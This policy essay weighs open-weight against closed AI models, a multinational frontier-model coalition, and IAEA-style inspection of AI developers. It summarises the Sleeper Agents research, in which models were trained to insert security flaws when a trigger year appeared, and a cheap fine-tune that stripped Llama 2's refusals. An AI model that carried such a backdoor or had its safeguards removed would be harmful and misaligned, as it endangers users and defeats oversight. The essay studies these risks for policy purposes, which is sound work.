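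The gap in months doesn't quite match the gap in points. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rises by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points should equal a lag of nearly seven months. The two can differ because a big new release widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months grows only if the followers then take longer than before to catch up. For example, on 20 April the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, with 153.5. Three days after Kimi came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and put Kimi almost 8 points behind. The scores are also uncertain by several points, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

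Two government testing bodies have found similar lags. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills and put it four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

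No European model has led the index. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, publishes the weights of many of its models. But Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models, which are four months behind, so Mistral's open-weight models must be further behind.

It is less clear whether the gaps are growing. The average open-weight lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. But the hacking figure comes from a narrower set of tests, and AISI's own measurements of hacking show the lag shrinking, with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models and four to seven for GLM-5.2.

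According to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026), the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. The percentages appear to refer to scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the top score is around 1,500, a 3.3 per cent lead means voters would prefer the closed model about 57 times in 100, up from about 51. The evidence as a whole suggests that the overall gap between open and closed models has widened a little since 2024, though the gap in hacking shows no clear trend.

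The gaps in performance between models are surprisingly small given the gaps in money and compute. The Next Web reports that American companies attracted 285.9 billion dollars of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies 12.4 billion, yet the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent. Epoch's data on individual models show the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 148. OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months earlier, took perhaps eleven times as many and scored 150. Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, took perhaps 86 times as many as Kimi and scored 147. Epoch calls its compute figures for the two American models speculative.

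This is probably partly because following takes less compute than leading. A follower knows which methods worked and can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. If so, a lack of compute may keep China and Europe from ever taking the lead, but it may not leave them far behind. The chip shortage is a bigger obstacle to running a model for millions of people.

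### Rivalry and wide use

A good deal of evidence counts against Macron's alarm. The lead changes hands often. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Companies would not need to release a new model every few months if they could safely neglect their customers.

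Price competition is strong too. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found in April that three open-weight models were comparable in intelligence to leading closed ones, for between a sixth and a half of the price. Because anyone may run a published model, no supplier can raise the price of that level of ability very far. AI revenue is much less evenly spread, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

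Access is also wide. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users, according to Epoch. Some earlier technologies took decades to spread this far. Europeans generally get new models at the same time as Americans. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that 11 per cent arrived late or not at all in the European Union and 7 per cent in the United Kingdom.

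Low prices and wide access do little to address Macron's complaint about who decides. Competition between companies matters more, because a customer who dislikes one company's decision can switch to another. But switching doesn't help when all the companies make the same decision, or when their government makes it for them. Public scores mostly cover released models, so a developer's unreleased models could give it a longer lead than the index shows.

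### Who decides on access

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at breaking into software. The company gave it only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. This caution was reasonable, since AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing.

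Still, a private company chose who could defend themselves with the model first, and no law governed that choice. Those outside the programme had to wait or find something else. By May, Mistral was building an alternative to Mythos for European banks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in a Superintelligence Europe newsletter, *The cyber sovereignty gap, measured* (2026).

Keeping a closed model private also only delays the spread of its abilities. If open-weight models trail in hacking by four to seven months, the delay is about half a year, or somewhat longer after an unusually big jump. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The fixes were already public, so this was easier than finding unknown flaws. Half a year still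 helps organizations that install patches quickly.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July. Export controls are rules on which technology may go to foreigners, and governments developed them mainly for weapons and machinery. They can work much faster on a model that people use over the internet, because the developer can switch off access the same day, whereas a state that had already bought machine tools would have kept them.

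Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that have seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat such a request as close to an order.

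This case is awkward for supporters of public control of AI. An elected government overruled a private company, which is roughly the power Pope Leo wants states to have. But foreign customers had no vote in that government, and they were no less dependent when Washington made the decision instead of Anthropic. An international body with a say over withdrawals might have given them a hearing, but arranging it might have taken longer than 19 days.

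The US government can control mostly closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the voluntary framework so far does not cover open-weight models, and the government could not recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. A French hospital that wanted a model nobody could take away would have had to download an open-weight one that was some months behind the best models, and the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

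## A frontier model built and shared by several countries

On 22 September, three days before he received the pope, Macron told the UN General Assembly that a "coalition des indépendants" (coalition of independents) should develop an open-source frontier model. He meant states that don't want to become vassals of the United States or China. They would pool their compute and their capacity to invest, and share the model, according to an AFP dispatch on Boursorama (2026).

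Trump rejected new international rules for AI in a speech the same day, the Romanian agency Mediafax notes. His opposition is less of an obstacle to a shared model than to inspections of American companies, because a coalition can train a model without the United States signing an agreement, though it would still need American chips.

### The coalition so far

Macron had been moving towards this idea for some months. In February he told an AI summit in Delhi that hegemony was not inevitable and that France and India should take an independent path together. But he praised India for choosing small models that run on a phone and Europe for building large ones, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). The projects he announced did not include a joint frontier model. Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats* reports that when Washington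 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two strongest models in June, Macron welcomed the recognition that such models can be dangerous but called the reaction "strictly nationalist".

Macron does not appear to have linked the shared model to the Élysée proposal. Press accounts of his speech to the pope do not mention the coalition. In the late November TIME interview that became Walt's *Emmanuel Macron Defends His Legacy* (2026), he described a "coalition of independence" and, separately, a world body to audit powerful models, according to Infokava's *Macron floats a "coalition of independence" from the US*. He also treated a European frontier model and international testing as separate subjects in a Politico interview, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The coalition and the testing body would need different members, because testing is most useful if the United States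 and China take part, and Macron defines the coalition by its independence from both.

No state seems to have joined the coalition or paid into it by early December. TIME's list of possible members includes Canada, Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia, with the European Union at the core, but Infokava reports that nobody has formally announced anything.

The closest thing to a pooled effort is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December. Its private partners have promised 800 million euros over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors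 (GPUs, the usual AI chips). That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. EFAI plans to work on simulation, learning methods and models of the physical world, so it is not building the model Macron described in New York. Its founders have not decided whether to publish the weights of any models it builds.

### The Bengio blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the most developed design, predates Macron's speech. It proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models jointly. The best known of its 29 authors is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in his field. Two others are officials of the Paris Peace Forum, according to the forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Macron helped start the forum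 in 2018, so the idea may have reached him through it, though nothing public shows that it did.

The members would be "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some compute but too little of everything to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues don't name any. They argue that if these countries rely on American or Chinese models instead, the supplier's government can read their data, worsen the service or cut it off, but if they hold back from using those models, their economies and armies fall behind. They think national champions wouldn't solve this, because each country would pay separately for the same infrastructure and still end up behind.

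The case for pooling is strongest on compute. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or thirty. Running it costs more with every user, so each country can pay for its own use. A companion article on the OECD's website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. The blueprint relies mainly on European machines: the German supercomputer Jupiter, with 24,000 GPUs, its French counterpart Alice Recoque, and five planned "gigafactories", data centres with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

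The argument about talent is weaker than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. An Indian-born researcher who has spent twenty years in California counts among the 87. The figure shows how many people a project might try to "call home", but it is little evidence of how many would come. The members would also share the data costs of cleaning text and paying experts to label examples, which companies now each pay separately.

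The blueprint recommends a few core sites, fewer than there are member states, so that enough good people work in the same place. Governments would oversee appointed leaders, who would run the project day to day. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the model might grow with their contribution. Abecassis and colleagues propose no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the governments disagreed.

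They also offer no plan for guarding the weights, which is a serious omission. They advise against relying on compute that is abroad or foreign-owned, since the supplier could tamper with the model or switch it off. But a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, so a spy would need to corrupt only one person with the right access, at whichever member's site had the weakest security.

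The members would decide whether to license the finished model, run it centrally for themselves or publish it. The blueprint, the best-known design, uses licensing as its example, which differs from Macron's "open source".

### The comparison with CERN

Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN's way of sharing costs. Each member state pays roughly in proportion to its national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total. Each state has one vote in the CERN Council, which decides ordinary matters by a simple majority and the scale of contributions by a two-thirds majority.

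If the coalition copied these rules and its members were the 27 EU states and the six other countries named above, the EU states would pay about 62 per cent of the cost, based on rough 2025 figures for national output. If the programme cost 10 billion dollars a year, France would pay around 1 billion, India 1.2 billion and Singapore less than 0.2 billion. India would probably ask for a discount, because it would pay more than France although its people are far poorer.

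Voting would be harder to settle. If the EU states voted separately, they would have 27 of the 33 votes, enough to pass even decisions that need a two-thirds majority. Canada and India would have little reason to join a body in which the EU states could always outvote them. If the EU voted as a single member, it would have only one of seven votes while paying 62 per cent of the costs. Some weighting between these two arrangements seems unavoidable. CERN never needed weighted votes because its members are mostly European states of comparable wealth.

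The comparison with CERN also fails because the coalition would have reason to keep its model secret. CERN's founding convention forbids work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so there is nothing to gain by stealing them. A frontier model can write software for cyberattacks and help plan a military campaign, and the coalition's members would want it partly for defence.

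CERN could also work slowly. Its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. The collider was still the most powerful in the world, because nobody else was going to build a bigger one. A language model released even fourteen months late would be well behind its competitors. CERN's annual budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs would not pay for one leading AI data centre.

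### How long would training take?

The training time depends on how much arithmetic the model needs and how fast the coalition's chips can do it:

T = C / (n × p × u)

C is the total number of operations, n the number of chips, p the peak operations per second of each chip, and u the utilization, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Large runs often achieve only around 40 per cent of the peak, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other.

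Developers no longer publish the training compute, C, of their best models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest training runs have kept growing about fivefold a year, close to their recent pace, they would now be around ten times that size. At the low end, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

On Jupiter, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10²⁶ / (24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds. That is 52 million seconds, or about 20 months. The table shows the same calculation for other pools, with every chip counted as an H100.

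| Pool | Chips | Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4 | Ten times Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI's proposed hours | 11,400 | 15 days | 3.5 years | 35 years |
| Jupiter | 24,000 | 7 days | 20 months | 17 years |
| Known large clusters in the G7 outside the US, October 2025 | 79,000 | 2 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| Five gigafactories | 500,000 | 8 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |

The coalition could therefore train a model like Kimi almost at once, if it had people who knew how. To train a frontier model, it would need the gigafactories and would have to take most of their capacity away from other users for months. Nvidia's B200 has over twice the H100's peak speed, so gigafactories full of B200s could cut the figure in the last row by more than half.

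Developing a model would take longer than the final training run alone, because developers also use compute for experiments and failed attempts. If the final run takes a quarter of the total compute, the five gigafactories would need four months to develop a model like Grok 4 and over three years for the larger model.

The five sites would also have to work on the same training run, combining their corrections to the weights after each step. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, the corrections come to 2 terabytes, which would take 40 seconds to send over a link of 400 gigabits per second. The chips may have calculated them in a few seconds. Engineers can let each site run many steps alone between exchanges, which avoids most of the waiting but may make the model slightly worse. If utilization still fell to 30 per cent, the run would take 39 days instead of 29.

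A group of rich countries could afford to build a frontier model. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost 700 million dollars at an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour. Abecassis and colleagues give a figure of the same order of magnitude for Grok 4, 480 million dollars excluding staff. Buying 500,000 chips would cost 17.5 billion dollars, assuming 35,000 dollars per chip including servers and networks. The EU has already committed over 20 billion euros to AI computing.

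Supplying the power would be relatively easy, at least in France. With cooling and networking, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so all five gigafactories would need 700 megawatts. The training run would use about 0.5 terawatt-hours, while France exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the figure Macron gave in Delhi. At 70 euros per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost roughly 35 million euros, a small part of the total cost.

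### Slow decisions and a moving target

*My favourite version of an international AGI project*, an essay on jointly developing human-level AI, lists bureaucracy as a drawback because it could make the project fall behind competitors. ITER, the fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, is a discouraging precedent. The partners signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the machine in 2016, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. One reason for the delay is that the partners contribute components made at home, which then have to fit together. The blueprint also allows contributions in kind, although chips and staff are easier to combine than reactor parts.

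Delay would make a shared frontier model more expensive because training costs keep rising. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the largest training run will multiply by 2.4 each year, from 0.48 billion dollars in 2025 to 6.6 billion in 2028. A coalition that agreed a budget at 2025 prices and trained its model in 2028 would have about a fourteenth of the money it needed. Haydn Belfield, who proposes an American-led partnership of allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), expects each run to cost between 10 and 100 billion dollars by 2030. The EU's envoy for AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, warned on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to narrow the gap, according to Realtid's *Macron ryter ifrån mot företagsledare*. EFAI does not expect to start operations until the second quarter of 2027.

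The blueprint proposes that the project avoid competing on scale. A director with a fixed budget and broad discretion could decide quickly, and the project could focus on research that companies neglect, such as making models more reliable. This is sensible, but reliability research does not by itself produce a frontier model. A better answer may be that the coalition only has to follow the leading developers. Kimi is some evidence that followers need much less compute than leaders, and a model half a year behind would do nearly everything a hospital or a tax office wants.

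Some would go further and give up on building frontier models altogether. *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2026) argues that AI's value lies in products built on top of models, and that countries need good local data and shared open tools for these more than enormous compute. This is probably right for most public services, but it is less convincing for defending software, where an attacker with a better model has the advantage.

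### American chips and Chinese models

A coalition of independents would at first depend on American companies for its chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede this in a footnote, and Macron does too. He has called Europe's dependence on Nvidia "very, very high", according to Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*, and said in December that it was very difficult to advance without TSMC and Nvidia, as Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) reports. He wants long-term contracts and more suppliers. Buying from AMD, one of EFAI's founding partners, would reduce dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States.

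Depending on chips is still less risky than depending on a hosted model, because an export ban would leave the coalition with the chips it already had and hurt only its next model. The coalition would also have some leverage, because the leading chip factories depend on the Dutch company ASML. But ASML's machines contain American parts, so the Netherlands would not be entirely free to withhold them. Belfield's partnership would avoid the problem by including the United States, but it would give up the independence Macron wants.

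An objection that is harder to answer is that Chinese open-weight models are already free to download and only some months behind the frontier. A coalition that spent billions on a model a year behind the frontier would have built something worse than its members could have had for free. To justify the expense on ability alone, its model would have to be within about six months of the best.

Abecassis and colleagues answer that open models carry licence restrictions, and that governments will probably stop their companies from publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. The licence argument is weak for models with permissive terms. The argument about future releases is stronger, because a country that relies on downloading Chinese models has no claim to the next one. A country may also distrust a model trained elsewhere. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues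 at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Even if China has not done this, the possibility gives a defence ministry reason to prefer a model whose training it has supervised.

The coalition could also train an existing Chinese model further, which would cost far less than training one from scratch. It would inherit anything hidden in the model's weights, but within months it would have a working model and an experienced team. This option deserves more attention than it gets, because the coalition might otherwise spend its first two years on procurement.

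### What Mistral would gain

Macron's plan would be good business for Mistral, the obvious European company to train a shared model. Boursorama's *Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026) puts the company's value at more than 21 billion euros, and eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project': CEO* (2026) reports that the French state holds an indirect stake. ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026) reports that in November Macron proposed raising about 50 billion euros over five years and securing a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028 to keep Mistral at the frontier. EFAI's first phase is supposed to bring together a little over 1 billion. A Brazilian minister comparing the two sums could reasonably conclude that France was mostly interested in its own company.

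Other governments also back their own companies. Canada is investing up to 1.6 billion dollars in Cohere, which is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha but will stay Canadian, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Canada has also obtained access to the EU's supercomputers for its researchers and start-ups. Its government is therefore willing to share machines while protecting Cohere.

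Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, denies that the company is Macron's personal project and expects support for it to outlast Macron's presidency. A public tender and joint ownership of the weights would do more than his denial to ease the suspicion. Publishing the weights would also help, because Cohere could then build on the same model. Mistral would still have the experience of training it, which may be more valuable than the weights. The coalition could spread that experience by hiring the engineers itself or by requiring a team drawn from several companies.

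### What happens when the weights are public

Publishing the weights would give members the firmest guarantee of access, because neither a government nor a coalition vote could take the model away from a country that had a copy and the chips to run it. A hospital could run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' data there. Researchers could study the model's internal calculations instead of only its answers. After the American cut-off in June, the French government's AI advisory council, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, defended open models partly on these grounds in *Dependence Day?* and warned that talk of existential risk was serving to justify restricting access to the best models.

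The same copies would reach everyone else, including people whose requests the model should refuse. Refusals are easy to train away. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one GPU and less than 200 dollars to train a small set of additional weights for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 on examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model then refused hardly anything in their tests. A company that hosts a model can watch for this kind of training and close the account, but it can't see what people do with a model file they have downloaded.

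Developers can make removal harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their filtered models resisted a good deal of later training on the missing material. But a user could still supply the information in a prompt. Filtering also wouldn't do much against hacking, since a model needs to understand how software breaks to repair it.

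The harm a release adds depends on what is already public. Attackers would gain almost nothing from the coalition's model if it were no better than the latest Chinese one. But if the project succeeded in building a model that was well ahead, publishing it would give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere.

In June Macron wanted better regulation of the most advanced models to keep them from authoritarian regimes and people who threaten cybersecurity. In September he wanted an open-source frontier model, which any authoritarian regime could download. He has not addressed this conflict. Abecassis and colleagues have a related problem. They predict that security agencies will stop other countries from releasing powerful weights, but the agencies of the coalition's own members would presumably object to such releases too.

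### Access without publication

The coalition could instead keep the weights on guarded servers and guarantee each member a share of the servers' capacity. Members could still adapt the model. For example, a health ministry could train a small file of additional weights on its own records, and the servers would load that file alongside the main model only for the ministry's requests.

The country that hosts the servers could seize them. Keeping copies of the model's weights in three member countries would let the other two keep running the model if one host cut off access, though each site would also be another place to steal from. The members could reduce the risk to stored copies by encrypting them and dividing the key, with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives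 one other point on the line. Any two points fix the line and reveal the key, but a single point is useless because lines of every slope pass through it. With a more complicated curve, the coalition could require any five of nine members to combine their points. Encryption protects the weights only in storage. Once the servers have decrypted them to run the model, the host might copy them from memory, so the coalition would also need tamper-resistant chips and foreign inspectors on site.

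Countries outside the coalition would have a motive to steal a model they could not use. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends that non-members also benefit, so that they have less reason to steal the weights or race to build their own. Giving poorer countries cheap access might cost the coalition little compared with training, but it would probably not satisfy China or the United States, which have the best intelligence services.

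The members could preserve part of what Macron meant by open source by agreeing to publish a model's weights once someone else had released a model of similar ability. If others caught up at their 2026 pace, a frontier model would stay private for perhaps half a year. A model that was already behind the Chinese models when it was finished could be published immediately.

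## International inspection of companies' models

An international body could also leave frontier models with the companies that build them and inspect their work. This would cost far less than training a shared model, but inspectors could enter a data centre in Tennessee only if the United States allowed it.

### Six powers, from weak to strong

The weakest useful power is to set common standards, such as a list of tests for dangerous abilities and rules for isolating a model during them. Developers and researchers supply what they know, and experts from the member states agree on a text. The standards have no automatic effect, but national laws and purchasing contracts can adopt them. Standards fail when nobody knows what to measure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a country might prove that a model scores below some limit on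 a test while nobody knows whether the test measures the danger. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan for American regulation is far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks or who should assess them.

Independent evaluators need access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off so that they can see everything it can do. They write up their findings, but the developer may still decide whether to release the model. AISI works on these terms in Britain, and the Paris Call promises outside testing without obliging anyone to allow it. A developer that chooses its own tester can choose a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for American law from June 2026, therefore calls for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system for assigning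 them, as The Decoder reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the leading companies already use outside testers, but nothing forces them to act on the results.

Incident reports let developers learn from each other's accidents. A company describes what happened, and the body warns the others and revises its standards. Anthropic's framework would give companies 15 days to report a serious security incident, but a company must first notice the incident and judge it serious.

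The body could also require developers to declare large training runs in advance, giving the number of operations, the site and the purpose, so that it could prepare its tests before training ended. The EU already puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent way to check the figures companies give. A compute threshold also misses efficient followers such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 but fell below the EU's threshold.

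Under licensing, a developer applies for approval instead of only making a declaration. It submits a risk assessment, test results and a plan for guarding the weights, and the body's staff or board approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. A licence can quickly go out of date because it is based on how the model behaved during testing. Customers may later connect the model to their bank accounts or laboratory equipment, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

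The strongest power is to stop a training run already under way. The evidence would have to come from live monitoring or inspectors on site, and somebody would have to decide within hours. For example, a director could order a halt, and the member states could vote within a week on whether to keep it in place. But the order would work only if the developer's home government enforced it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, but leaves open what should happen after inspectors find a violation.

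### How the nuclear agency works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons don't turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. Each state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. The agency then does a kind of bookkeeping for each site:

unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

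If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and ends with 546, then 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so small measurement errors matter at large plants. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms.

Nuclear inspectors check records, but they also seal containers, install cameras, take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work, and study satellite images, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. They have to establish that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Completeness is harder to establish because inspectors must look for sites the state hasn't mentioned. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors broader access, is voluntary, as *From Disclosure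 to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes.

The agency's director general reports the findings to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The process can take years. An exile group revealed two secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002, but the Board didn't refer Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declaration didn't match their samples. The Board referred the case in 1993, but the member states could not agree on a response that worked, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

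### From plutonium to chips

States would declare AI chips, data centres and large training runs. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, which makes this easier because the organization could register each one at the factory. It would also have to find the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips using only public sources.

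Inspectors would account for computing use in chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose its owner declares 45 million for training, 22 million for serving customers and 3 million for repairs. That leaves 2 million unaccounted for, less than 3 per cent of the total. But at 40 per cent of peak speed, 2 million chip-hours is enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the size at which the draft treaty would ban a training run. The IAEA has the same problem at big plutonium plants, where a small percentage of the material can be enough for a weapon.

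Even perfect records would not show whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which other experts can repeat. Eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous wherever they are kept. But experts who test the same AI model can disagree about what it might do, and a new way of prompting it may reveal an ability they all missed.

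Weights also differ from plutonium in that a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A plutonium theft reduces the stock, but no count of chips or files will reveal that weights were copied. Inspectors would instead have to check who has access to the weights and whether the company would notice a large transfer out of its network.

Private ownership of AI is less of a novelty for international inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, they regularly visit privately owned chemical plants. States sign the treaty and pass laws that require their companies to admit the inspectors.

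The politics of nuclear inspection would be harder to transfer to AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The five recognized nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would mainly need to inspect the United States and China, which already have the technology and would gain less from such a bargain. Both also have a veto in the Security Council, so referring either country to the Council would achieve little. The members of an AI body would need a penalty they could apply themselves, such as refusing to buy uninspected models.

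### What inspectors could check today

Inspectors could start with staff interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work, which need no new technology. Baker and colleagues count these as three of six largely independent layers of verification. These methods rely on people, so how well they work depends on how many employees know of a violation and how loyal they are. The other three layers are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Some versions of the devices and sensors can be added to existing chips, but engineers still have to build and test much of this equipment.

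Satellites can already find the largest sites. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such sites are mostly detectable and smaller ones much harder to detect, though this threshold rests on a single analysis. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take four years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, so a developer would need a far bigger and more visible site. The same chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. Satellites are therefore fairly good for policing frontier-sized runs but not for enforcing the treaty, so it forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

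A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this among the methods that could work with existing technology, and suggests using export controls to try out methods for later AI agreements.

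To check what a declared run did, inspectors could repeat small parts of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training. The inspectors pick some intervals at random, start from the saved weights, run the declared data through the declared program, and see whether they get the next saved version. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and the inspectors repeat *k* of them, they will find at least one false interval with probability

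1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of a run's intervals are false, checking 60 will find a false one about 95 per cent of the time. In a run with 10,000 intervals, this would repeat only 0.6 per cent of the computation. The method has unsolved problems, partly because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips. It also confirms only that the declared run took place, so inspectors would still need the chip-hour accounts to check for undeclared runs.

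A counter inside each chip could make those accounts much more reliable. H100s already count their operations, but their counters are meant for finding faults rather than for resisting a dishonest owner. Ansari, who rates 20 hardware mechanisms, cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make the counters harder to introduce.

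Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for technology that is not yet available. An inspector in the data centre relies less on verification features built into the chips. But states would have to want an agreement very badly to accept foreign inspectors in their most valuable buildings. Agreeing on inspection rules could also be slow. The IAEA had existed for well over a decade before states agreed on its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s.

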